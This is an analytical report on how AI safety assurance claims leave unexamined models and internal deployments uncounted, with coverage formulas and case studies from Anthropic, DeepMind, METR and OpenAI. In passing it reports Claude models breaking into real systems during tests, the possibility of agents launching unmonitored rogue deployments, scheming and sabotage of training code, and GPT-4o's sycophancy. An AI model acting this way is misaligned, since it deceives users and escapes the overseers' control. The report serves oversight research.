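# The denominator problem in AI safety assurance claims

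## What an assurance claim covers and what it leaves uncounted

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that an AI system or a developer's practice is acceptably safe. Suppose an AI company declares three systems to an auditor, who examines and passes all three. The auditor would report three passes out of three whether the company runs only those three systems or thirty. The result omits the denominator, which is the total number of systems that exist or run. Without that number, a claim can be correct about every system examined but provide no information about unlisted ones.

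### Models, deployments and the documents about them

A modern AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Running the weights on an input to produce an output is called inference. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, producing a second set of weights that may behave differently from the first. A deployment is a set of weights running with particular tools, permissions, safeguards and users. One set of weights can be used in many deployments. For example, a company might use the same model for a public chatbot and for a coding agent that can change files on the company's own servers.

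An internal deployment is one that does real work inside the company that developed the model. Definitions vary at the edges. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reserve the term for systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop that condition and include any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition suits a count better. A company may sell a model and also run it in-house with other tools and fewer restrictions, and the narrow definition would leave the in-house deployment out. (Laws draw the line in several further places.)

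Assurance claims reach the public in a few standard kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A system card is a developer's report on one model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one with each release. A risk report covers the company's risks as of a given date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, requires these reports to consider the models' capabilities and safeguards together.

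An audit is done by someone outside the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole organisation. For that reason, it recommends that audits cover internal deployments, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

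The denominator of a claim is the set of systems a reader would take the claim to apply to, whether or not anyone has listed them. Coverage is the share of that set that the assurance work examined. Both depend on the claim's wording. "This model, as customers reach it through our website, passed these tests" has a denominator of one and may well have full coverage, whereas a reader may take "our models are safe" to apply to everything the company runs. Coverage also needs a unit, because a company could test the deployments that handle nine-tenths of its inference and still test only a tenth of its deployments.

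### Two missing denominators

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) uses the term for a problem with incident rates, which divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, or exposure. When reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or companies may have deployed twice as much. The count of harms alone can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Regulators can largely avoid this problem for self-driving cars by dividing crashes by miles driven, but exposure is harder to define in medicine. In a hospital, it could be every inference, every clinical decision that a model informs, or every patient encounter in which a model is active, and each choice gives a different rate for the same harms.

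In Santoro's article, the missing number is exposure. This report extends the phrase to a missing population of systems, which the article does not do. The two numbers are related because total exposure is the sum of every system's use. Leaving a system off the list omits its use from the exposure total and, if nobody traces its failures, its incidents from the count of harms. Suppose a company's listed systems cause 10 incidents in a million sessions and an unlisted one causes 90 untraced incidents in another million. The company would report 10 incidents per million sessions, when the true figure is 50.

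A complete list of systems would not be enough to determine exposure. In recruitment, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. Nearly all the adopters are known, but the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes is not.

### How much a partial examination can establish

The cost of a missing denominator is easy to calculate. Let c be the coverage, p the fraction of examined systems that are unsafe, and q the fraction of unexamined systems that are unsafe. The unsafe fraction of the whole population is then

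cp + (1 − c)q.

The examination yields p. It puts no limit on q, which could be anything from 0 (every unexamined system is safe) to 1 (every one is unsafe). Putting those two values into the formula gives the range:

cp ≤ unsafe fraction ≤ cp + (1 − c).

Take a company with 500 systems whose auditor examines 100 and finds one unsafe. Here c is 0.2 and p is 1%. At best that one system is the only unsafe one of the 500, or 0.2%. At worst all 400 unexamined systems are unsafe as well, which makes 401 of 500, or 80.2%. The range narrows only as coverage rises:

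| Coverage (c) | Lowest possible unsafe share | Highest possible unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

*Each row assumes that 1% of the examined systems are unsafe.*

The width of the range is 1 − c, whatever the value of p. Testing the same 100 systems twice as carefully gives an auditor a better estimate of p but doesn't narrow the range. When c is unknown, the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the auditor can conclude very little about the whole. The auditor still knows that 99 of the tested systems passed and one failed. In the opening example p is zero, so the unsafe share is zero if three systems exist and anywhere from zero to 90% if thirty do.

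Most readers assume, usually without noticing, that the unexamined systems resemble the examined ones, rather than reasoning from the worst case. If q equals p, the formula gives p, and the unsafe share in the example is 1%. Under the weaker assumption that unexamined systems are at most ten times as likely to be unsafe as examined ones, the upper limit falls from 80.2% to 8.2%. Such assumptions need support, usually from random selection, since a random sample tends to resemble its population. But an auditor cannot draw a random sample of systems without a list of all of them.

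Developers have a large say in what outsiders see. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that safety testing depends on companies voluntarily giving evaluators access to private models. A developer may choose to give access to the systems it has prepared best.

### Why internal deployments may not resemble released ones

The assumption of resemblance is weakest for internal deployments. Stix and colleagues gave the main reasons in 2025, though they called their account speculative because outsiders had so little evidence. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, so staff who want the most useful tool have a motive to loosen them. Labs also have weaker commercial reasons for caution when no customer is involved, because their reputation and customers' trust are less at stake. They experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request,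 including harmful ones that a released model would refuse. An internal system might also have permissions that no company would grant to a customer's chatbot, such as reading and writing proprietary code, launching computing jobs, and perhaps altering the training or oversight of its own successors.

Later sources are less tentative. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, state that internal systems face fewer restrictions. They explain that a company might reasonably accept this because it controls the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Anthropic, in its recommendations for the industry, also tells developers to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces".

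Changes over time make the resemblance even less likely. Customers want a stable product, so a released model has a fixed version that someone can test. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned daily and connected to new tools during February. By March it may be substantially different, although each change looked minor. It may also have split into several variants for different jobs, which staff keep changing separately.

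The internal period can last weeks or months. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The evaluation organisation METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before public release comes too late to prevent misuse by staff, or sabotage by a model already at work inside the lab.

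None of this determines q. For some risks, q could be lower than p, since a malicious stranger cannot type requests into a system that only employees can reach. For risks that grow with a system's permissions, such as an agent damaging the code it maintains, there is good reason to expect q to be higher. The 80.2% upper limit is therefore not a forecast, and there is also little evidence for the 1% that a reader would get by assuming q is close to p.

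### Three ways a system goes uncounted

Some systems fall outside a document's stated scope. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report and the review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to Mythos Preview. A reader who overlooks this footnote may wrongly cite the review as a judgement on Anthropic's models in general. The same gap exists across the field. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that external assurance currently leaves risks from internal use before release largely unexamined.

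A developer may also know of a system and not declare it, though not necessarily to deceive. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosure can tip off competitors to a new training run well before release, and that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. Outsiders have few ways to notice the omission. An internal system, as Kwon and Casper observe, generates none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a released product generates whether or not the company wants them, and regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist.

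In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described "Model 2" in a new risk report. The model appears to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that staff already "heavily used" it. Anthropic volunteered this information, but if the company had left Model 2 out, a reader of the report would have had no obvious way to tell.

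The third cause is harder to fix through honesty because the developer has lost track of some models or their uses. Stix and colleagues mention that some organisations appear to let employees fine-tune base models, producing derivatives that are hard to track and that other employees may reuse without checking. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises outsiders to assume that a company cannot see all internal uses of its models unless it specifically says it can.

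A search Anthropic ran in 2026 shows how a sincere count can fall short, although it counted transcripts (records of model runs) rather than systems. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, was not satisfied with the company's answers and asked in a follow-up letter what period, models and evaluation types those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

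In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its original search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The original search had seemed complete because Anthropic measured its coverage against its own list of relevant transcripts, and that list was incomplete.

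From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where some 50,000 outside contractors generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Even a complete list of the company's models might not have revealed this, because the fault was in the deployment.

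Companies may eventually have deployments that no employee set up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, concludes that agents working there could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment" and might have had a reason to. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing. A company that compiled its list of systems by asking its staff would miss such a deployment.

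## Deciding what counts as one system

Two people counting the same company's AI systems can reach very different totals, because "system" can mean anything from a whole model family to a single task. The example developer, a company invented to illustrate this, has done one large pretraining run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. It now uses 25 sets of weights derived from that run in 60 deployments, 10 external and 50 internal. Twelve of the internal deployments can change the code that trains the company's next models.

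The company has released one of the 25 sets of weights. That set runs in all 10 external deployments, which account for 80% of the company's inference, measured in computing operations. The company's published report covers only tests of the released weights in those 10 deployments.

### Five possible units

The coarsest unit is the pretraining run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act. It treats everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers derive models from one another in ways that blur the boundaries. They may train one model on another's outputs (distillation), store the weights with less precision (quantisation), or merge several sets of weights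 into one. (Outside companies that modify a model face a different test, based on whether they use more than a third of the original compute, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).)

Counting each pretraining run as one system suits flaws that every model built from that run might inherit, such as dangerous knowledge from the training data. Developers can easily count large runs because there are few of them and someone has to reserve the computing power in advance. But this count leaves out later training, which can remove a model's refusals or make it a much better programmer. The Commission expects providers of the riskiest models to keep assessing them throughout their life rather than rely on one early test.

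Counting sets of weights separates these descendants, so a helpful-only variant, for example, would be listed apart from the released model. Maheshwari and colleagues note that helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard model during training, and that Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Since training can produce many snapshots, the count needs a limit, such as "weights that somebody is using". A developer could make the count from its own storage and job records, but outsiders can see only what it releases.

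Models with identical weights can be quite different products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Counting systems by their weights would treat the two as one. One product can also use two models. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a query, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A test of Fable 5's weights alone would not show how the product handles those queries.

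Counting deployments means considering what a model can access. Stix and colleagues sort an internal system's possible permissions into reading (say, the company's research code), writing (new code or data) and executing (putting that code into effect, perhaps with no human approval). Two deployments of the same weights can differ on all three. The hard part is finding where one deployment ends. Kwon and Casper describe AI systems that call other AI systems, modify code those systems depend on, and launch training runs, which makes it difficult to separate one system from another. Staff may also be able to change a deployment's instructions and tool connections themselves. A workable rule is to count two setups as separate deployments whenever their permissions, safeguards or user groups differ. Only the developer can apply this rule, and to do so it needs its teams to record what they set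 up.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and an agent run is one such task from start to finish. Logs of runs can contain traces of activity that belongs to no listed deployment, including a rogue deployment. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a figure that is roughly a count of runs.

Counting runs depends on logging, which had been off for the contractor chats at Anthropic. Runs also vary greatly in length, so a plain tally would give a ten-second lookup the same weight as a two-day engineering job. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their models usually work without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

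Inference is the finest unit and the closest to exposure in Santoro's sense, so it fits claims about how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Developers can measure it in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), hours of chip time, or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also count the chip hours. Charnock and colleagues would accept any of the three measures, averaged over a month, when a company reports how much of its internal inference goes to internally deployed models.

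The choice of measure can change the share of inference that tests appear to cover. Suppose a company tests only its public model, which handles 80% of its tokens, while its internal models need four times as much computation per token. The tests cover 80% of inference by tokens but only 50% by FLOP. Volume is also a poor guide to danger, since a deployment that edits training code once a day may be dangerous while using almost no inference.

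### One report, five coverage figures

The example developer's report has a different coverage for each unit:

| Unit | Total | Examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Inference | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Deployments | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Sets of weights | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Deployments that can change training code | 12 | 0 | 0% |

All five figures are correct, so the company could say that it had tested its model, a critic could reply that it had tested one model in 25, and both would be telling the truth. Even if every test was a pass, under the formula for partial examination unsafe systems could still account for as much as 83% of deployments, though no more than 20% of inference. The unsafe systems could include all twelve deployments that can change training code.

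The 100% in the top row also depends on the generous convention that a pretraining run counts as examined once somebody has tested any model derived from it. If the convention required tests of every set of weights derived from the run, coverage would drop to zero. The 4% is similarly generous if the released weights also run in some internal deployments with other tools and fewer safeguards, because the company has then tested them in only some of their uses.

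An outsider would struggle to work out most of this table. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers for the total number of internal deployments active at any one time, but gave this a lower priority than questions about what the models do, how autonomously they work and how the company monitors them. That order is sensible for understanding a company's practices, but a reader with full answers to the higher-priority questions still could not calculate the 17%.

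### When a change makes a new system

Systems change after testing, so a count also needs a rule for when a tested system has become a new one. Further training produces new weights, so a count of weights would include the result as a new system. New tools, wider permissions, a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) and the removal of a safeguard all leave the weights unchanged, so only a count of deployments can include the changed system as new. The easiest change to overlook is an increase in inference compute, where the same model with the same tools gets more computation for each task. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Test results at a low setting therefore may not hold at a high one.

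Counting every change as a new system would make the list useless, so developers need a test of materiality, meaning whether a change is big enough to matter. Under Maheshwari and colleagues' scheme, an internal system needs reporting if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safety features, or have been trained in a way that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out, such as training to reason in numerical form rather than in human language. Adding a single tool, fixing a bug in a tool or updating a system prompt does not by itself make a system reportable.

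The EU's code of practice for these models is stricter about tools. Kwon and Casper report that it lists access to additional tools, along with more inference compute, as a reason to update a model's safety report. Neither approach works well if it treats all tools alike. A tool for reading calendars changes very little, whereas one that edits training code would turn an ordinary assistant into a thirteenth deployment of the kind the example developer never tested. It makes more sense to ask what the system can do now that it couldn't do when it was last tested. The same goes for prompts. Stix and colleagues use a definition of "AI system" that includes certain prompts as well as the weights, because those prompts strongly influence what the system can do. A prompt that gives the model a new job probably can't wait for the next periodic review, though a typo correction can.

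Even a good test of materiality fails if the developer applies it to each change separately. In Kwon and Casper's example of a system that drifts between January and March, the company does not have to tell anyone, because each step was immaterial under its own criteria. Suppose a company re-tests a system only when a change raises its capability score by at least 10%, and each change raises the score by 2%. After 30 changes, which take six weeks at one per working day, the score is 81% higher (1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.81) and the company has not re-tested. If the company had compared each new version with the last version it tested, it would have re-tested after the fifth change (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10).

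Forking makes drift harder to track because each copy of a tested system diverges from the original at its own pace, while people may still rely on the one assessment. A developer that tracks only the main version would miss changes in the branches, so each branch needs its own comparison with the last tested version.

Changes can also interact. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. This was a single release rather than slow drift, so it is only indirect evidence about internal systems. It does suggest that a developer can't safely add up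 the effects of changes measured separately, and has to test the combined system.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose quarterly reports as a secondary check for small changes that add up. These reports would catch the accumulated change in the numerical example, but possibly not until several weeks after the system's score had risen by 81%. A fixed schedule is more useful as a supplement to a running comparison with the last tested version than as a replacement for it.

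### Which models count as internally deployed

Researchers also disagree about which systems to count as internal. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, count only systems exclusive to the developer. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks", whether or not the developer also sells it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, machine learning engineering, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

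Maheshwari and colleagues take a position in between. They include all unreleased models, plus internal deployments of released models that have enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

| System | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks | Unreleased or enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Released model with special permission to change training code | Depends on "system" | Counted | Counted |
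| Released model, set up as for customers, that generates training data | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Unreleased model that only analyses users' behaviour | Counted | Not counted | Counted |

The entry in the second row is unclear because it depends on what counts as one system. Charnock and colleagues take "AI system" to mean the weights. Under that reading, customers have access to the same system, so its use is not exclusive, and this is their main objection to the definition. Stix and colleagues include the prompts and other settings in the system, which makes the in-house version a separate system that no customer can use, so it counts. Part of the dispute would disappear if both sides said whether they were counting weights or deployments.

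Deciding what counts as one system also depends on which risks matter. Charnock and colleagues argue that oversight of a model doing sensitive work should be the same whether or not the company also sells it. This is persuasive for sabotage, because a released model that generates training data could corrupt a successor just as an unreleased one could. They would call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models" and study them separately, partly because it is harder for outsiders to assess their capabilities and the damage if someone stole them.

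They also expect their definition to exclude few of these models, since a model that only the developer can use is very likely to do privileged tasks. That may be true today, but Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that uses a highly capable system, with full access to detailed data on its users' behaviour, to make its products more engaging. If the model did nothing else, it would fall outside the list of privileged tasks, even though the stakes could be high.

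### Choosing a unit and a threshold

Each unit suits some risks and not others, so the choice of unit should start from the harm being assessed. The following procedure gives a count that fits that harm.

1. Write down the harm and how it would come about. "Sabotage" is too vague to count anything by, while "an agent inserts a flaw into the code that trains the next model" is specific enough.
2. Choose the unit that differs where the danger differs. For theft this is the set of weights, since a thief needs only one copy. For misuse by customers it is the external deployment, because safeguards vary between products. Sabotage calls for deployments sorted by permission, an inherited flaw for pretraining runs, everyday error rates for inference, and unauthorised activity for agent runs.
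3. Set an inclusion threshold, which says how risky or how heavily used a system must be to enter the count.
4. Decide when a change creates a new entry, and compare each version with the last one tested.
5. Decide what "examined" means, for example whether testing one deployment of a set of weights is enough to count those weights as examined.

The threshold for counting a system usually takes the most thought. Kwon and Casper contrast functional and mechanical thresholds. A functional threshold depends on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical threshold is a number, such as a limit on cumulative inference compute. Functional thresholds target risk better, but regulators can't easily check a company's answers to these questions. Mechanical thresholds are easier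 to verify, though they may include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The two work best together, with a system counted if it meets either. The mechanical threshold also determines when to count an experiment that has gradually become routine work without being formally deployed.

Capability alone is a risky threshold for deciding which systems to include, because a weak model that monitors other AI systems could let a dangerous action through. Stix and colleagues limit their report to highly advanced systems because they consider small, specialised ones less likely to cause severe harm, but they mention monitoring models as a possible exception.

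Some assessors avoid a full count by examining only the worst case. Maheshwari and colleagues would let a developer with several similar internal models report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies rather than particular models, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. This approach avoids much of the testing, but someone still has to know the candidates before picking the worst. A weaker model with permission to change training code may also be more dangerous than the most capable one.

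For the risk of sabotaged training code, the example developer should count the 12 deployments that can change that code, plus any others that can direct one of the 12. Its report covers none of them. Testing the 12 would raise coverage by deployment only from 17% to 37%, and might barely change coverage by inference, but it would raise coverage of those 12 from zero to 100%. For misuse by customers, the developer should count the 10 external deployments, all of which its report already covers.

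## Finding the scope of safety cases and developers' reports

The example developer's report covered none of the 12 deployments that mattered most for sabotage. A reader would have to work out the report's scope to discover this. In real documents, the statements about scope may be scattered across an introduction, a chapter on a particular model, a footnote and an appendix.

### Eight questions about scope

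Before reading the evidence, a reader can copy out the main claim word for word and then look for answers to the questions below. If the document doesn't answer one, the reader should record "not stated" rather than a plausible guess.

1. **Which weights?** Look for a model's name and version. "Our most capable model" identifies a model only for someone who knows what the others are.
2. **At what date?** The cut-off for the evidence may be weeks earlier than the date of publication.
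3. **With what tools and permissions?** Check in particular whether the model can change training code.
4. **With what safeguards?** Check whether any variant or group of users goes without them.
5. **For which users?** "Internal" could mean one research team or every employee of a parent company.
6. **What does the document exclude?** Exclusions often sit in footnotes and in sections on "other models" or "limitations".
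7. **What would end the claim's validity?** It could be a date, a stronger model, a new tool or an incident.
8. **Does the developer state that its list of systems is complete?** Without that statement, the list supports claims only about the systems on it.

AI safety cases tend to be unclear about how long they remain valid. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares them with safety cases in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly address whether a system is safe at deployment, and they may remain in circulation long after the developer has changed the system.

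### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

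Six outside reviewers then examined the case, each for about a day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind's unusually explicit argument but find the system poorly defined. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" but gave little detail on which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. The phrase might include the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

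These details could change the conclusion. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. The update reached that many machines because ordinary checks failed, without anyone needing to hide it. Someone judging Gemini 2.5 Pro would want to know what the model could change, as well as how well it could hide.

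The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which may have a fuller, unpublished description. They also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research. Either way, a reader of the published document would have to write "not stated" beside several of the eight questions.

### What system cards leave to inference

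The reviewers also read the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google regularly tests its models against alert thresholds, which give early warning of dangerous capability levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. The safety claim therefore covers untested models that may not have existed when Google wrote the card.

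This is reasonable only if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests. The reviewers doubt that they will, because situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so developers have a reason to increase them. Progress can also come in jumps. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary release cycles.

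In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) based its argument on Claude Opus 4, set out the conditions under which the report would also cover a future model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Readers can use such conditions to check whether the claim covers a new model. Google's rule instead covers any model the company develops before the next test.

OpenAI discloses some relationships between its models. Charnock and colleagues cite a card in which the company describes its mini and nano models as "smaller" and "faster" variants of its flagship models. Readers can infer that these models are related, but not how many other variants OpenAI made or which ones its staff use. OpenAI has also disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The disclosure doesn't show how many other internal deployments were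 used on training runs.

System cards are also limited by their timing, because developers publish them when they release a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal work not tied to a particular release, such as ongoing AI research, may then go unreported. They prefer a separate report on a regular schedule.

### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that the report covers its activities as a whole and that it considered all its models, including those it runs only internally. The individual arguments are narrower. Most of the analysis concerns Opus 4.6, though the analysis of one weapons risk also covers Claude Sonnet 4 because that model has weaker protections. Shorter sections cover variants, including a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests.

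Small differences in wording affect the scope. Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 "our most capable model" in the summary, but the chapter on sabotage also uses "our most capable deployed model". The second description would still be true if Anthropic had a more capable model that it had not yet deployed. An appendix lists all Claude models by release date. Readers of any such list should check whether it includes models that have no release date.

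In its review of the February chapter on automated research and development (R&D), METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. One of the errors was a small denominator problem, in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A lack of public reports would be very weak evidence for a model that never leaves the company.

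A developer can also describe its safeguards wrongly in good faith. In a February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons while they were off for the contractor chats that The Next Web described. A later review found no evidence of misuse, but nobody could have discovered the gap by reading the report.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on coverage dates, unreleased models and the review before internal deployment. Anthropic published it on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. The main misalignment analysis covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and a short section near the end of that chapter covers other models.

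thezvi counts two internal models in the August report. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even inside the company. Model 2 is stronger. It scored 62.8% on an internal test of 449 real R&D problems from Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

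Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. Some of the others may never do real work, and those would not count as internal deployments. The statements don't give the number of exploratory versions, so although readers can tell that Anthropic assessed Model 2, they can't tell what share of its internal models it assessed.

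### What METR could see in its two reviews

METR reviewed two chapters of the August report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers could judge whether the argument held for the models it described, but without other records they could not check whether Anthropic had left any models out.

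METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One of Anthropic's warning thresholds is doubling the pace of its research compared with working without AI, and the company had judged that it was still below this.

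Readers of the November work have much less to go on than METR did. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. However, METR was studying how much AI speeds up research, which does not require a full count of Anthropic's systems.

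Code names can also distort a count. The companion study discusses a model called "Model 3 Early". Four days later, METR (2026) explained in a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 that "Model 3 Early" was the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 it had evaluated. Anyone who listed the models in both documents but missed this explanation would count one model twice.

### How long internal use precedes disclosure

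Few figures exist for the time between a recent model's first internal use and its announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues give one, a minimum of six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic allowed 24 hours for stress tests of that model's alignment before deploying it widely to staff.

Some dates come from METR's pre-release work, which included 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates a cybersecurity test of an early version of Opus 4.6 to January 2026. These dates prove that a model existed, but not that staff were already using it for real work.

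| Model | Earliest sign of the model | Public disclosure | Length of internal use before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Test in January 2026 | By February 2026 | Unknown, though internal use came first |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use | 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Model 2 | Internal use by July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | At least 30 days |
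| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR's tests over 10 business days | September 1, 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR's tests over 10 business days | September 22, 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations of September 23, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | Unknown, though the model existed at least 47 days before |

*The figure for Model 2 assumes that Anthropic's description of its use was already true on the report's coverage date.*

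The table gives a minimum period of internal use for only two models, both from Anthropic, so it can't show what is typical of the industry or whether the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house would be unusual today.

Even an honest developer's reports can miss internal use because of their timing. Suppose a company sets a coverage date every 26 weeks and reports only the models in internal use on that date. If staff use a model for six weeks before the company releases or retires it, the chance that a coverage date falls within those six weeks is 6/26, or 23%. With coverage dates every 13 weeks, the chance rises to 46%. A model that stays in use will eventually appear in a report, but if it enters use the day after a coverage date, the next one is nearly 26 weeks away. If the company then takes 30 days to publish, as Anthropic did in August, the total delay is about 30 weeks.

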